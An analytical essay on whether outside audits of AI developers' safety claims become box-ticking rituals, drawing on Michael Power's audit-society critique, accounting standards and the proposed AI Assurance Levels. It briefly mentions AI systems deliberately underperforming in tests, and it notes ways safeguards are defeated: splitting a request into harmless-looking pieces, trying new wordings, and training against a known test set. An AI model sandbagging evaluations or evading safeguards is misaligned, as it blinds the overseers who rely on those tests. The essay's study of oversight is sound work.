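# Whether third-party assurance of AI safety claims avoids ritual compliance

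## Audit, assurance and ritual compliance

In third-party assurance of AI safety claims, an outside body examines an AI developer's claims about the safety of its systems and tells other people how far they can rely on them. A safety claim is a statement by a developer, about a system or its own practices, that could turn out to be false. For example, "Our safeguards block at least 99% of requests in a prohibited category" is a safety claim because someone could send such requests (for instructions on making a weapon, say) and count how many get through, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

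*Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports that governments already rely to some extent on third-party assurance of AI, whether or not they plan to regulate the technology. Since the 1990s, critics of audit, chief among them the accounting scholar Michael Power, have argued that organised checking tends to produce paperwork and comfort instead of the knowledge people wanted. Asking whether checks of AI safety claims will do the same requires a few terms, most of them from accountancy and the sociology of regulation.

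### Three parties and four parts

Assurance, properly defined, gives people justified confidence in a claim through evidence and argument. *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's accountancy institute (ICPAU), gives the everyday meaning, which is any work that gives its recipient confidence. That definition is too broad because it would include an effective advertisement.

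The accounting profession has stricter rules in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), requires every engagement to have at least three parties. The responsible party, which for an AI safety claim is the developer, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner examines it and reports. People in AI call the practitioner an auditor, an evaluator or a verifier, and "assurer" here covers all of them. The users are those who will act on the report, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. The assurer can be neither the developer nor a user. The developer can be one of the users, but not the only one. It can also hire the assurer, and often does.

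Definitions differ on whether a hired assurer is a third party. In *Going pro?*, a study of the AI assurance trade based on 15 interviews with professionals and experts, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine. Their glossary lists an assurer with such a contract as a "second party", though they acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice and that people call both kinds of work an "independent audit". In the wider sense, a third party is any body that neither made the claim nor relies on it. This includes hired auditors, so readers can't tell from the label alone who paid.

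Whatever the parties, an engagement has four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

Accountants distinguish between the thing being assessed, here the safeguards, and the information about it, here the 99% figure. In an attestation engagement, the developer measures the safeguards and the assurer examines whether the resulting figure is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the assurer does the measuring.

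Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. To meet this test, the 99% claim would have to specify which requests belong to the category, whether a partial answer counts as blocked, which version of the system it covers, and what pool of requests the 99% is a percentage of. Until somebody settles these points, the claim is too indefinite to be judged true or false. It also matters who settles them. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard includes the advice that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users chose or helped choose the criteria.

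More evidence may not make up for poor quality. The standard gives two rules of thumb, while warning that there are exceptions. Evidence from outside the examined organisation is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and direct observation by the assurer is more reliable than asking. An assurer who sends requests to the system therefore usually gets more reliable evidence than one who asks the safety team how its own test went.

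The assurer gives a conclusion in a written report, and it need not be favourable. The assurer can qualify it (the claim holds "except for" some matter), give an adverse conclusion, or disclaim, which means declining to conclude because there isn't enough evidence. If a developer withholds access the assurer needs, and no other procedure can fill the gap, the assurer cannot give a clean conclusion.

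### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two grades of assurance, which differ in how much risk the assurer accepts of passing a materially wrong claim. For reasonable assurance, the assurer works until that risk is acceptably low. For limited assurance, the assurer accepts a higher risk, and typically examines fewer items, relies more on questions to staff and tests the organisation's controls less. Even limited assurance must raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and it can range up to just short of reasonable assurance. Neither grade is ordinarily expressed as a number, and assurers use professional judgment to decide where a given engagement falls. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assurers check samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

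A reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its safeguards block at least 99% of these requests is fairly stated in all material respects." A limited-assurance conclusion is a double negative: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is wrong." How much a reader should rely on the negative form depends on how hard the assurer looked, so a limited-assurance report ordinarily has to describe the work in more detail and must say explicitly that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. An assurer who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

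The proposed AI Assurance Levels would apply the idea of graded confidence to AI. They form a four-step scale for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

### Two ways to tell audit from assurance

An audit is an independent examination of a subject against set criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. In professional usage, it is a strong kind of assurance. Masomo Msingi's copy of the profession's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* sets out the convention for past financial information, where accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement an audit and a limited-assurance engagement a review. Consulting is not assurance, and neither is work on "agreed-upon procedures", where the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner alone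 is responsible for deciding which procedures to carry out.

People in AI use the terms more loosely. Groves and colleagues treat audit as a type of assurance and note that many people use the words interchangeably. They also distinguish a technical audit, which measures properties of a system's inputs and outputs, such as accuracy or bias, from a compliance audit, which might check whether a team has completed certain processes. People in policy debates often turn this into a distinction between audit and assurance, using "audit" to mean checking conformity to a list and "assurance" to mean testing whether a claim is true. This conflicts with accounting usage, because ISAE 3000 allows assurance on a claim of compliance with a law.

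The question of ritual compliance depends on the difference between checking conformity and checking truth. Whether audit is a kind of assurance is a matter of classification and doesn't affect safety. An assurer could give a flawless reasonable-assurance opinion that a developer followed its own testing policy, and the reader would still not know how many prohibited requests get through. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that AI assurance is meant to validate claims about performance and risk. Some also thought that technical standards, which others welcomed for their consistency, often narrow both the assurance process and its results.

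### Ritualism, from Merton to the nursing home

The idea of ritual compliance starts with the American sociologist Robert Merton. His 1938 theory, which EBSCO summarises in a reference article, describes five ways people adapt to their society's goals and to the approved means of reaching them. The conformist accepts both. The innovator pursues the goals by illegitimate means, as a robber does. The ritualist faithfully follows the approved means but has given up on the goals. Merton found ritualists in bureaucracies, where even officials acting in good faith learn to follow a rule to the letter. In time, following the rule becomes an aim in itself, and they cannot adjust when it stops serving its purpose.

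*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) applied the idea of ritualism to regulation, drawing on research into nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia from the 1980s into the 2000s. It defines regulatory ritualism as accepting the established methods of securing a regulatory goal while losing all focus on the goal. Ritual compliance is regulatory ritualism by those who must comply. An organisation carries out the required checks but loses sight of their purpose, so a reader can learn little about safety from the result.

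One of their American cases shows ritual compliance, with a nursing home and its inspectors each carrying out their part of the procedure. An earlier round of enforcement had required the home to write goals into its residents' care plans. It did, and one goal was that a resident would smoke in the room on only three days a week. Meanwhile, staff had filled out no medication sheets for a month. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a nursing home lawyer had recently given them a rough time over another case and they did not want to repeat the experience.

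Braithwaite and colleagues list ten types of ritualism. In documentation ritualism, for example, a nursing home keeps correct records while giving poor care. In rule ritualism, officials write a rule instead of solving the problem, which can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. An inspector fails a home under a broad standard. The home complains that another home in similar circumstances passed, and its trade association asks for tighter wording. Consumer groups agree because they think vague standards are unenforceable. Legislators can please both sides by splitting the broad standard into two narrow ones, and later into four. By 1986 American nursing homes faced more than 500 federal standards and, in most states, at least as many state ones. Inspectors seldom got extra time for a new rule, so they checked all the others a little less carefully.

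An assurer needs precise criteria, or there is no definite claim to test. But years of reasonable people asking for precision left the nursing-home regulators with a list too long to check well. This evidence comes from one industry, so it is better used to form hypotheses about AI than to predict what will happen. The researchers also did not find ritualism everywhere. Their measurements of compliance in Australian homes were unusually consistent, with agreement between raters of 0.93 to 0.96, which they credit to the design of Australian regulation. They also describe people at many levels of the system who resisted ritualism and overcame it.

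A single report seldom reveals ritual compliance, because an empty check and a thorough one can produce the same written conclusion. Readers can learn more from many reports by counting how often an assurer issues qualified, adverse or disclaimed conclusions. If it almost never does, that is a reason for suspicion. A low count is weak evidence by itself, since every developer examined may have been telling the truth, but it becomes worrying once failures start to emerge through other sources.

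Letting the examined party pick the evidence is also a bad sign. Braithwaite and colleagues saw nursing homes bring in extra staff, flowers and pets when they knew an inspection was coming. In 2005, the researchers accidentally arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney and found staff finishing an aerosol treatment of the whole building to dull the smell of urine. A developer has a similar opportunity if it decides which test results to hand over or which version of a model the assurer can examine. Sometimes the assurer correctly reports a fault, but the developer neither fixes it nor withdraws the claim, and users carry on as before.

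### One claim, checked two ways

A figure in *Harmful consequences of bureaucratic rigour for aged care residents* (2019) contrasts asking "Was it done?" with asking whether it achieved the desired outcome. A third party checking the claim that safeguards block at least 99% of requests in a prohibited category would do very different work depending on which question it was trying to answer.

| Part of the engagement | Ritual check | Substantive check |
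|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer has a policy of blocking at least 99% of these requests | The deployed system blocks at least 99% of these requests |
| Criteria | A policy exists and the developer ran a test | Fixed definitions of the category, of "blocked" and of the pool of requests |
| Evidence | The policy document and the developer's summary of its test | Requests that the assurer chose and sent to the system customers use |
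| Conclusion | The developer has a testing process in place | The measured rate, its margin of error and the requests that got through |

Everything in the ritual column can be true. It also has some value, because a developer with no policy and no test would be worse. But a system that blocked only 80% of the requests could pass.

The substantive check can also fail, most simply because the sample is too small. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards let through no more than 1% of requests, and the assurer sends 50 requests, all of which are blocked. If the true rate were 2%, the assurer would still get this result about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% get through, the assurer needs 299 requests without a failure, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If one request gets through, the assurer needs 473.

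These sums assume that the assurer draws requests at random from the pool the claim is about, but people who want to misuse a system try wordings until one works. Braithwaite and colleagues also list random-sampling ritualism, which means choosing a random sample for the sake of statistical inference while neglecting to look for problems. The assurer therefore needs both a random sample to test the 99% figure and a deliberate search for wordings that defeat the safeguards. The report should give the results of the search separately because they do not belong in the average. Both sets of results describe the system as it stood during the test, and a developer can change its safeguards the following week. Under ISAE 3000, an assurer who reports on a process draws no conclusion about whether it will keep working.

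## The case that assurance repeats the rituals of audit

A substantive check can become a ritual without anyone acting in bad faith. Michael Power explained how in *The Audit Explosion*, a 1994 pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, and then in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published in 1997). He was writing about Britain after the reforms of the 1980s, when the government gave hospitals, schools and local agencies more freedom to manage themselves but still wanted central control. Audit was a way to do both, and it spread from company accounts to teaching, medicine and the environment. In the book, Power argued that people had come to expect more of audits than they can deliver. He also thought that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful results that nobody intended.

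### Power's argument

An outsider cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so auditors examine how the organisation checks itself. An auditor of surgery, for instance, might read the minutes of the hospital's quality committee and never see an operation. Power called this "control of control". Josephine Maltby, an accounting scholar and one of his most direct critics, quotes him in *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007) as writing that auditors inspect the organisation's "own system for self-monitoring" and not its "real time practices".

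If a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 99% of prohibited requests, control of control means checking the developer's testing policy instead of measuring the block rate. Assurers are most tempted to do this when the work itself is expensive to observe. Sending a few hundred requests to an AI system costs far less than watching a few hundred operations, so an assurer with access to the system has less excuse for checking only the paperwork. But assurers will probably have to rely on records for some other safety claims, such as that staff act on alerts or that customers get the same version the developer tested.

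Power then argues that organisations change so that auditors can examine them. They write down objectives, keep records they would not otherwise keep, and set up audit committees and internal audit departments. Auditors encourage these changes and so help decide what counts as good performance. *‘The Audit Society’ in action* (Cumming, 2014), a doctoral thesis on audit in Scotland's health service, describes research by Yves Gendron and colleagues on the state auditors of the Canadian province of Alberta. The auditors repeatedly told public bodies to adopt performance indicators, even after the government rejected the advice, saying that it already had adequate ways to account for its services. Public servants were sceptical at first but came to treat the auditors as experts on the subject. In the resulting system, programme managers defined and measured their own performance, and the auditors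 reviewed the process.

Like Alberta's indicators, a block rate is attractive because it is a single number backed by a log. It's much harder to audit whether someone could assemble dangerous instructions from twenty harmless-looking conversations. A developer that wants a clean report has a reason to assign its staff to the block rate, even if its own experts worry more about the conversations.

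According to Cumming, Mary Bowerman, Christopher Humphrey and David Owen argued that Power was wrong to blame audit, which was at most a side effect of managers' and ministers' wish to measure performance. In 1998, for example, the British government introduced agreements that set measurable targets for its departments, but nobody audited whether the departments met them. Bowerman and her co-authors therefore preferred the term "performance measurement society". Power replied that whether a figure is audited matters less than whether it was designed to be auditable. Cumming finds this convincing, but it makes Power's theory harder to refute, because Power can now count both audited and unaudited figures in its favour.

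In the third step, people take comfort from knowing that an audit took place, and few of them ask what the auditor did. Power held that "submission to audit establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit". Cumming cites a study by Malsch and Gendron (2009) of financial analysts, who publicly cite audited accounts as a basis for their work. In interviews, the analysts said they based their recommendations mainly on how much confidence they had in a company's managers after meeting them. They still had a reason to promote public trust in audit, because it made their own advice look more rigorous.

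A clean report is weak evidence if the assurer also passes most false claims. Suppose a reader thinks the 99% claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the assurer passes 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. A clean report should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only about 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). If the assurer passed only 10% of false claims, the same report should raise it to about 90%. Power fears that the public treats the weaker report like the stronger one, and that nobody involved has much reason to correct the mistake. Auditors can charge for the assurance people think they are getting, and regulators can appear to have provided it.

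Maltby objects that this leaves out everyone who would like a better audit. Investors, employees and creditors lose money when auditors miss a failing company, and some of them know it. Charities and trade unions campaign for environmental and social audits because they expect to learn something, and the companies concerned often resist. Her example of a report that a company paid for and did not welcome is Ernst & Young's audit of a Vietnamese factory making Nike shoes, which became public in 1997 and found lethal dangers to the workers. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a paid auditor can deliver bad news, which would be hard to explain if audits produced nothing except comfort.

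Finally, when an audit fails, people ask for more auditing. If a company collapses soon after a clean report, people usually blame a careless auditor or loose rules, and both explanations lead to more checking. Cumming studied a case at NHS Lothian, a Scottish health board where significant gaming of waiting-time figures came to light in 2011 and 2012. An internal investigation, a review by the accountancy firm PwC and a national review by Audit Scotland followed. She concludes that the government used the ritual appeal of audit to restore public confidence in reported performance across the health service. But by her account the PwC report also turned a local issue into a national crisis. The same audit could serve as ritual for ministers and still give the public information that was missing from the board's earlier reports.

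### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two opposite ways audit can fail inside an organisation. In decoupling, the organisation sets up a separate unit to deal with auditors, and the work carries on as before. In colonisation, the demands of audit spread into the work and reshape it around what auditors can check. Cumming notes that Power meant these as ideal types, which researchers should not expect to find in pure form.

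Her example of decoupling is McGivern and Ferlie's (2007) study of hospital consultants who had to undergo formal appraisal. The consultants adopted its vocabulary and went through the process, which made them look properly supervised, but neither the process nor its findings changed how they treated patients. An AI developer could similarly hire a team to prepare documents for assurers while its engineers released models on the old schedule.

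As an example of colonisation, Cumming cites research by Skærbæk and Thorbjørnsen (2007) on the Danish Defence Force, which introduced a new accounting and performance system. The force separated military from administrative units, appointed "super users" of the system and made its use part of senior officers' duties, so that promotion came to depend on it. Some officers embraced the system because they believed in it, and others because it would help their careers. Some remained sceptical, but the supporters came to outnumber them. Denmark's national audit office had played an active part in developing the system, which exposed it to the charge of acting as a consultant on a system it was supposed to examine independently.

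Colonisation is not always bad for safety. If assurers measure how often the deployed system blocks dangerous requests, and engineers reorganise their work to raise that rate, the public gets roughly what it wanted. The harm depends on how closely the measure matches the aim. Engineers who know the assurer's test set can train the safeguards to block those particular wordings and do little about other dangerous requests.

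The evidence for both failures is mixed, even in the public services where Power expected to find them. Arnaboldi and Lapsley (2008) studied Best Value audit, a scheme for continuous improvement in Scottish local government. Cumming reports that they found little of the box-ticking that decoupling would predict. They also found only partial colonisation, because managers resisted the philosophy behind the scheme and neither ministers nor auditors changed the councils' culture. Many managers nonetheless believed that they spent more time making themselves auditable than doing their jobs. This is a third kind of failure, in which the checks use up the time needed for the work. *Decoupling managerial audit* (Kitchener, Kirkpatrick and Whipp, 1999) tested Power's predictions in English children's homes run by local authorities and found that social workers' older habits of autonomy were resilient.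 Staff put the audit into practice only partially, and "sometimes" as a ritual.

Findings about social workers and doctors may not apply to AI developers. Both professions had long-established norms and enough independence to resist audits they disliked, and some practitioners presumably resisted because they thought the audits were bad for the people in their care. An AI company that resists an audit may also be trying to protect a product launch.

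### Audit culture and the regress of trust

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose own profession was under audit, wrote in an article on British universities that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits" (Strathern 1997). The article is also the source of the usual wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, the developer's 99% figure might be informative while engineers collect it for their own use, but less so once a contract or a regulator requires it.

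Strathern (2000) observed in *The Tyranny of Transparency* that academics accept accountability in principle but regard performance indicators as artificial. They know that the exercise tests how easily their work can be audited, yet they take part and submit figures they do not quite believe. If safety researchers at an AI company felt the same way about its published block rate, an assurer could learn a good deal by asking them why.

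The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright argue that audit turns contested political choices into technical matters for experts, which hides the ideology behind them and takes them out of public debate. The 99% claim contains such a choice. If users send a million prohibited requests, a system that meets the claim exactly will let 10,000 through. That might be tolerable if the requests are for insulting verse, but not if they are for help making a weapon. An assurer can establish whether the rate is 99%, but has no special authority to say whether 99% is enough. A clean report can still leave readers thinking that someone has settled that question.

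The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith lectures that audit and performance targets produce the mistrust they are supposed to cure. Targets create perverse incentives, and people who notice begin to suspect that hospitals and schools care more about their scores than about patients and pupils. As Cumming recounts, she pointed out that people still use the services of the doctors and teachers they supposedly no longer trust. This is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, since most patients have no other doctor to go to. Her alternative, which she called intelligent accountability, would give institutions some room to govern themselves in ways suited to their tasks, and would require them to account for their work to people with the time and experience to judge it. She did not think reports improve by becoming wholly standardised or endlessly detailed. For an AI developer,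 this would favour a long conversation with people who understand how safeguards fail over a certificate that reports a percentage.

Power is less hostile to checking than his critics sometimes suggest. His complaint was that people trust auditors uncritically and seldom evaluate the audit process itself. Cumming quotes his remark that the audit society reflects "a tendency not to trust trust". People still trust, but they trust the auditor instead of the doctor or the manager. This leads to a regress. If nobody may rely on a developer's word about its safeguards without an assurer, it is hard to see why anyone should rely on the assurer's word without a second assurer, and so on. A public body that oversees assurers would only add another layer. The checking has to stop at some point, and whoever does the last check must be trusted without one.

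Extra assurers in the chain can still be useful if each one gathers new evidence, for example by sending new requests to the deployed system. Confirming that the previous assurer filled in the right forms adds very little. A chain can also end in a test that others can repeat, so that readers need not trust the last assurer. This is difficult for safeguards, because publishing the test requests so that anyone can repeat the test would also let the developer prepare for them.

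Lapsley and Lonsdale (2010), whom Cumming also discusses, are more optimistic. They suggest that auditors can help build public trust in government agencies, provided they make their own work more effective. Power could accept this, but he claims that auditors seldom make that improvement, because audits provide comfort whether or not the work was effective.

### Whether a new name helps

Power would have expected little from replacing the word "audit" with "assurance". People who recommend assurance for AI sometimes contrast it with audit, which they associate with checklists, but *The Audit Explosion* already treated quality assurance, meaning the certification of an organisation's procedures for managing quality, as part of the growth of auditing. Power later said that he had overstated the role of financial auditing. According to Cumming, he came to think in 2003 that the focus on auditable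 systems probably began in quality assurance. If so, control of control started in one of the practices now called assurance.

Some large accounting firms have already rebranded their audit work as "assurance". Cumming cites Humphrey and Owen, who observed in 2000 that this had happened during the previous decade, while audit fees were falling. They meant this as an objection, since it suggested that financial audit was losing ground. Power's essay *The audit society* (2000), subtitled "second thoughts", accepted that the word "audit" might have become less important since his book, but maintained that his arguments could apply to other forms of monitoring.

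This flexibility annoyed his critics most. Maltby complains that he declined to define audit because he thought what auditors really do matters less than how people use the idea. She shows where this leads by citing a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles and a Scottish school project in which children carry out a "health audit" of their snacks. A concept that covers these as well as the audit of a bank explains very little. Cumming replies that the idea may be influential because it is vague. That plausibly explains why politicians like audits, but it is less helpful for predicting whether a particular kind of check will work.

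For AI, the useful part of Power's argument is narrower than his rhetoric suggests. He gives good reasons to ignore what a check is called, but they don't show that all checks are alike. An assurer who draws fresh requests and sends them to the system customers use is examining the primary activity, so "control of control" describes that work poorly. To cover these assurers, Power's theory would have to predict that they will drift back to examining procedures, perhaps because developers restrict access or because a procedure is easier to defend in court. This may well happen, but it is still a prediction about a new field.

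### The thin evidence, and Power's revisions

Maltby accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". In 2003 Power wrote that the challenge for researchers was to gather evidence of audit's negative consequences. Researchers who look only for harm will not learn how often audits cause it or how often they work. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable, and it is like judging a medicine's safety by interviewing only the patients who fell ill. Christopher Hood and colleagues made this criticism in those terms in 2004, after studying public management in eight countries. Maltby reports that they found the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically.

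Maltby also thinks Power had the history wrong. Power presented the audit of company accounts as the model that spread to everything else, but officials were auditing the English Exchequer in the twelfth century. Maltby also cites research on the cotton-spinning companies of nineteenth-century Oldham. Their many small shareholders each had one vote and appointed amateur auditors from among themselves. They relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers published. By the end of the century, large investors who preferred inside knowledge to audit had bought them out and changed the rules to one vote per share. The small shareholders checked accounts they relied on themselves, which may be why they wanted the checking done properly, but they would not count as third parties under the definitions used for AI assurance.

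Maltby's paper ends by calling Power's whole argument "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable", on behalf of academics, doctors and civil servants who think the public should trust them. Cumming, whose thesis starts from the premise that Power was broadly right, finds this shrill. She notes that Maltby was answering a short essay of 1994, not the fuller book, and that Power explicitly rejected any return to unaccountable professional privilege. In his 2008 reply, Power conceded that he had not based his work on systematic analysis of data, and said that he had been building a theory and addressing larger questions. This is a fair defence of the book as a source of hypotheses, but the book does not prove that AI assurance will fail.

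Power became more willing to acknowledge weaknesses in his argument over time. In his 2000 essay, he said that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers had yet to show the audit explosion was more than a British phenomenon. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) returned to three weaknesses that critics had raised: he had concentrated on the United Kingdom, tended to choose cases that fitted his argument, and offered no theory of how the effects of audit persist and change.

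*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) tries to explain why performance audits keep spreading despite decades of criticism from academics and practitioners. Its explanation is the audit trail, the ordinary process by which people in an organisation produce records that someone else can trace and check. Power argues that people who do this repeatedly become disposed to keep doing it. Even if they know the figures are crude, they come to treat them as the facts about performance, and they extend the same methods to new areas without anyone requiring it.

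This could happen with the 99% figure. An engineer defines a category of prohibited requests for one test and records the result. The next test uses the same category so that the results are comparable, and managers start to follow the number each month. After a year, people at the company treat the category as the definition of "prohibited requests", including those who remember how hastily the engineer chose it. An assurer who accepts the company's definitions will then find everything consistent.

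But in the same article, Power accepts that auditing is not inherently harmful and "may be value-enhancing". A value such as safety or diversity can be too vague for an organisation to act on, and accounting for it makes it visible and gives people something definite to manage. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who said that the cost of patient care was only an idea of health economists until accountants made it something a hospital could work with. A block rate might do the same for an AI developer. Managers who see it fall from 99% to 94% after an update have a reason to delay the release that a general commitment to safety might not have given them. Power now describes the problem as a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for values, a very different tone from his work in 1994. His model is theoretical, and he did not measure how often the benefits outweigh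 the risks.

In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) also asks whether digital technology changes his analysis, and calls for research on how his themes need adjusting as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur. An AI system can log every request automatically, so the record no longer depends on what an employee chose to write down, but somebody still has to decide which requests count as prohibited.

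### Power's remedies

*The Audit Explosion* describes two styles of control, A and B. Under style A, private experts from outside check an organisation at a distance and after the event, usually by looking at one number. They trust its staff very little and aim to discipline them. Under style B, people inside the organisation check the work on the spot while it is going on, and draw on several kinds of mostly qualitative evidence. Staff have more freedom and enjoy more trust, and the public can join in discussing how well they do. Power thought Britain had moved much too far towards style A.

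Third-party assurance of the 99% claim falls almost entirely under style A, whether the test is rigorous or ritual, because in both cases an outside private expert reports on a single number after the event. Power's two styles therefore don't distinguish whether a check is distant and numerical from whether it gives accurate information, and for AI the two matter separately. A well-designed measurement of the block rate would be both style A and informative.

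Parts of style B would also be hard to recommend to a regulator of AI companies. High trust, autonomy and internal checking would let a developer assess its own product, and the developer benefits from a favourable result. Power had in mind teachers and doctors, whom he thought the audit explosion had treated with too much suspicion. Even for them, he did not want to abolish outside scrutiny.

He proposed more qualitative checking by people close to the work, who can notice problems that no indicator records. He wanted the people affected by an organisation to have the right to make their own inquiries, so that they would not have to depend on an expert's summary. He saw whistleblowing as a source of information that formal audit cannot replace. Formal audit would remain, but with a smaller role and more modest claims about what it can establish.

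For the safeguards, this would mean still measuring the block rate but not treating it as a complete measure of safety. Someone with experience of misuse would spend time with the engineers and read the requests that got through, because ten failures that all produce usable instructions for a weapon matter more than a hundred that produce nonsense. An employee who knew that the assurer had tested a more cautious version than the one on sale would have a protected way to report it. Rights of inquiry are more difficult. Customers and outside researchers would have good reason to ask for the successful requests, so that they could see what the safeguards miss, but the same list would show others how to get past the safeguards. A developer could use that danger as an excuse to disclose nothing, so someone else would have to decide who sees the list.

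## The case that rigorous third-party assurance avoids ritual

One answer is that an assurer should see the list and the public should get a summary. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, and a large group of colleagues propose arrangements of this kind in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The developer could publish the summary itself, with a statement from the assurer that it is fair. Brundage and his colleagues share several of Power's worries about checking, but they attribute the problems to design faults that they think can be corrected, such as letting a developer choose what the assurer sees.

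Frontier AI auditing, as proposed here, means verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. The evaluation is needed because some developers claim very little. An assurer could easily verify the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system", but nobody would learn anything from it. The assurer therefore also checks the developer's conduct against the law, good industry practice and the developer's own policies. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and deals mainly with those that keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) private.

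### Why published information is not enough

A developer knows its safeguards well but has a stake in how they are judged, while an outsider may have no such stake but usually sees only what customers see. Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders' limited access to become a bigger problem. A developer may use its most dangerous system only inside the company, or sell a less restricted version to selected customers. It may also have good reason to withhold details, such as how it thinks someone could use the system to make a weapon. Future systems may deliberately underperform in tests, which would be hard for an outsider to detect from their answers alone.

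They describe the state of outside testing at the end of 2025 as poor. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer could buy, through an API (the interface by which software sends requests to a model). Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Developers sometimes changed a model during a test, or swapped in a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. Many developers would not promise to keep the evaluator's questions out of later training. Some of this account rests on their own experience of such testing, because little of it is public.

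They acknowledge that ordinary access has one advantage. If a developer knows which accounts belong to the assurer, the assurer cannot find out how the developer's monitoring responds to an unknown user. For the 99% claim, an assurer would want privileged access for some tests and an anonymous account for others.

Their main argument for looking inside the company concerns what they call abstraction errors. An assurer makes one by examining a part correctly and then drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds, and the 99% claim could suffer from all of them:

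- The assurer tests the main chatbot, while a special version for one large customer runs without the filters.
- The assurer tests the right model, but a week later the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- The system blocks each dangerous request it recognises, but a user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and gets the same help.
- The public product has strong protection, but thieves copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run it with no safeguards at all.

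The 99% figure could be accurate in each case. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should audit the whole company, even though this is much harder than auditing a product.

### Why they expect box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues expect checking to turn into a checkbox exercise unless someone works to prevent it, and they do not assume that deeper access will keep assurers honest or curious. One reason is Goodhart's law. Another is that standards bodies take years to revise their rules while AI systems change within months, so an assurer who faithfully applies outdated criteria may miss new dangers. But loose criteria let developers shop for an assurer who interprets them leniently.

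Evidence comes from other industries. In company auditing, inspectors from the American body that oversees auditors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking, even after the reforms that followed the collapse of Enron. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns.

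A more encouraging example is penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its computer systems. The testers try anything that might work, often combining several small weaknesses, and then help the company repair what they find. A successful break-in is hard to dismiss as paperwork, though a failed attempt is weaker evidence because a government's hackers might still succeed. Still, penetration testing is a real trade in which companies pay outsiders to find their weaknesses, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Power's theory.

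### AAL-1 to AAL-4

The AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ mainly in what the assurer can examine and what it still has to accept without checking.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the assurer takes on trust | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | No glaring problem in the system examined |
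| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice; at least several months | A partial view of how the model produces its answers; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | In the areas examined, the company did what it said |
| AAL-3, high | Everything the company does, by default; several years | Full view of models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one assurer is honest and competent | The claim is very likely true, and remains so |
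| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has found a way round the checks that their designers never imagined | The claim holds even if the company tries to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but suggested early and late 2027, respectively, as possible though uncertain dates with large investment. Their cost estimates are just as uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term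 goal for the most advanced companies.

Suppose an assurer has three weeks for an AAL-1 assessment. It sends the system 1,000 requests drawn at random from the agreed pool, and four get past the safeguards. The assurer can then say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of such requests would get through (five would have been too many). It can also switch off the filters that screen requests and answers to see how much of the result depends on them. The assurer might report, "In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no evidence that the safeguards let through more than 1% of these requests." This double negative is the form that a limited-assurance conclusion takes. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call an engagement this slight an audit. The assurer still has only the developer's word that customers get the system it tested.

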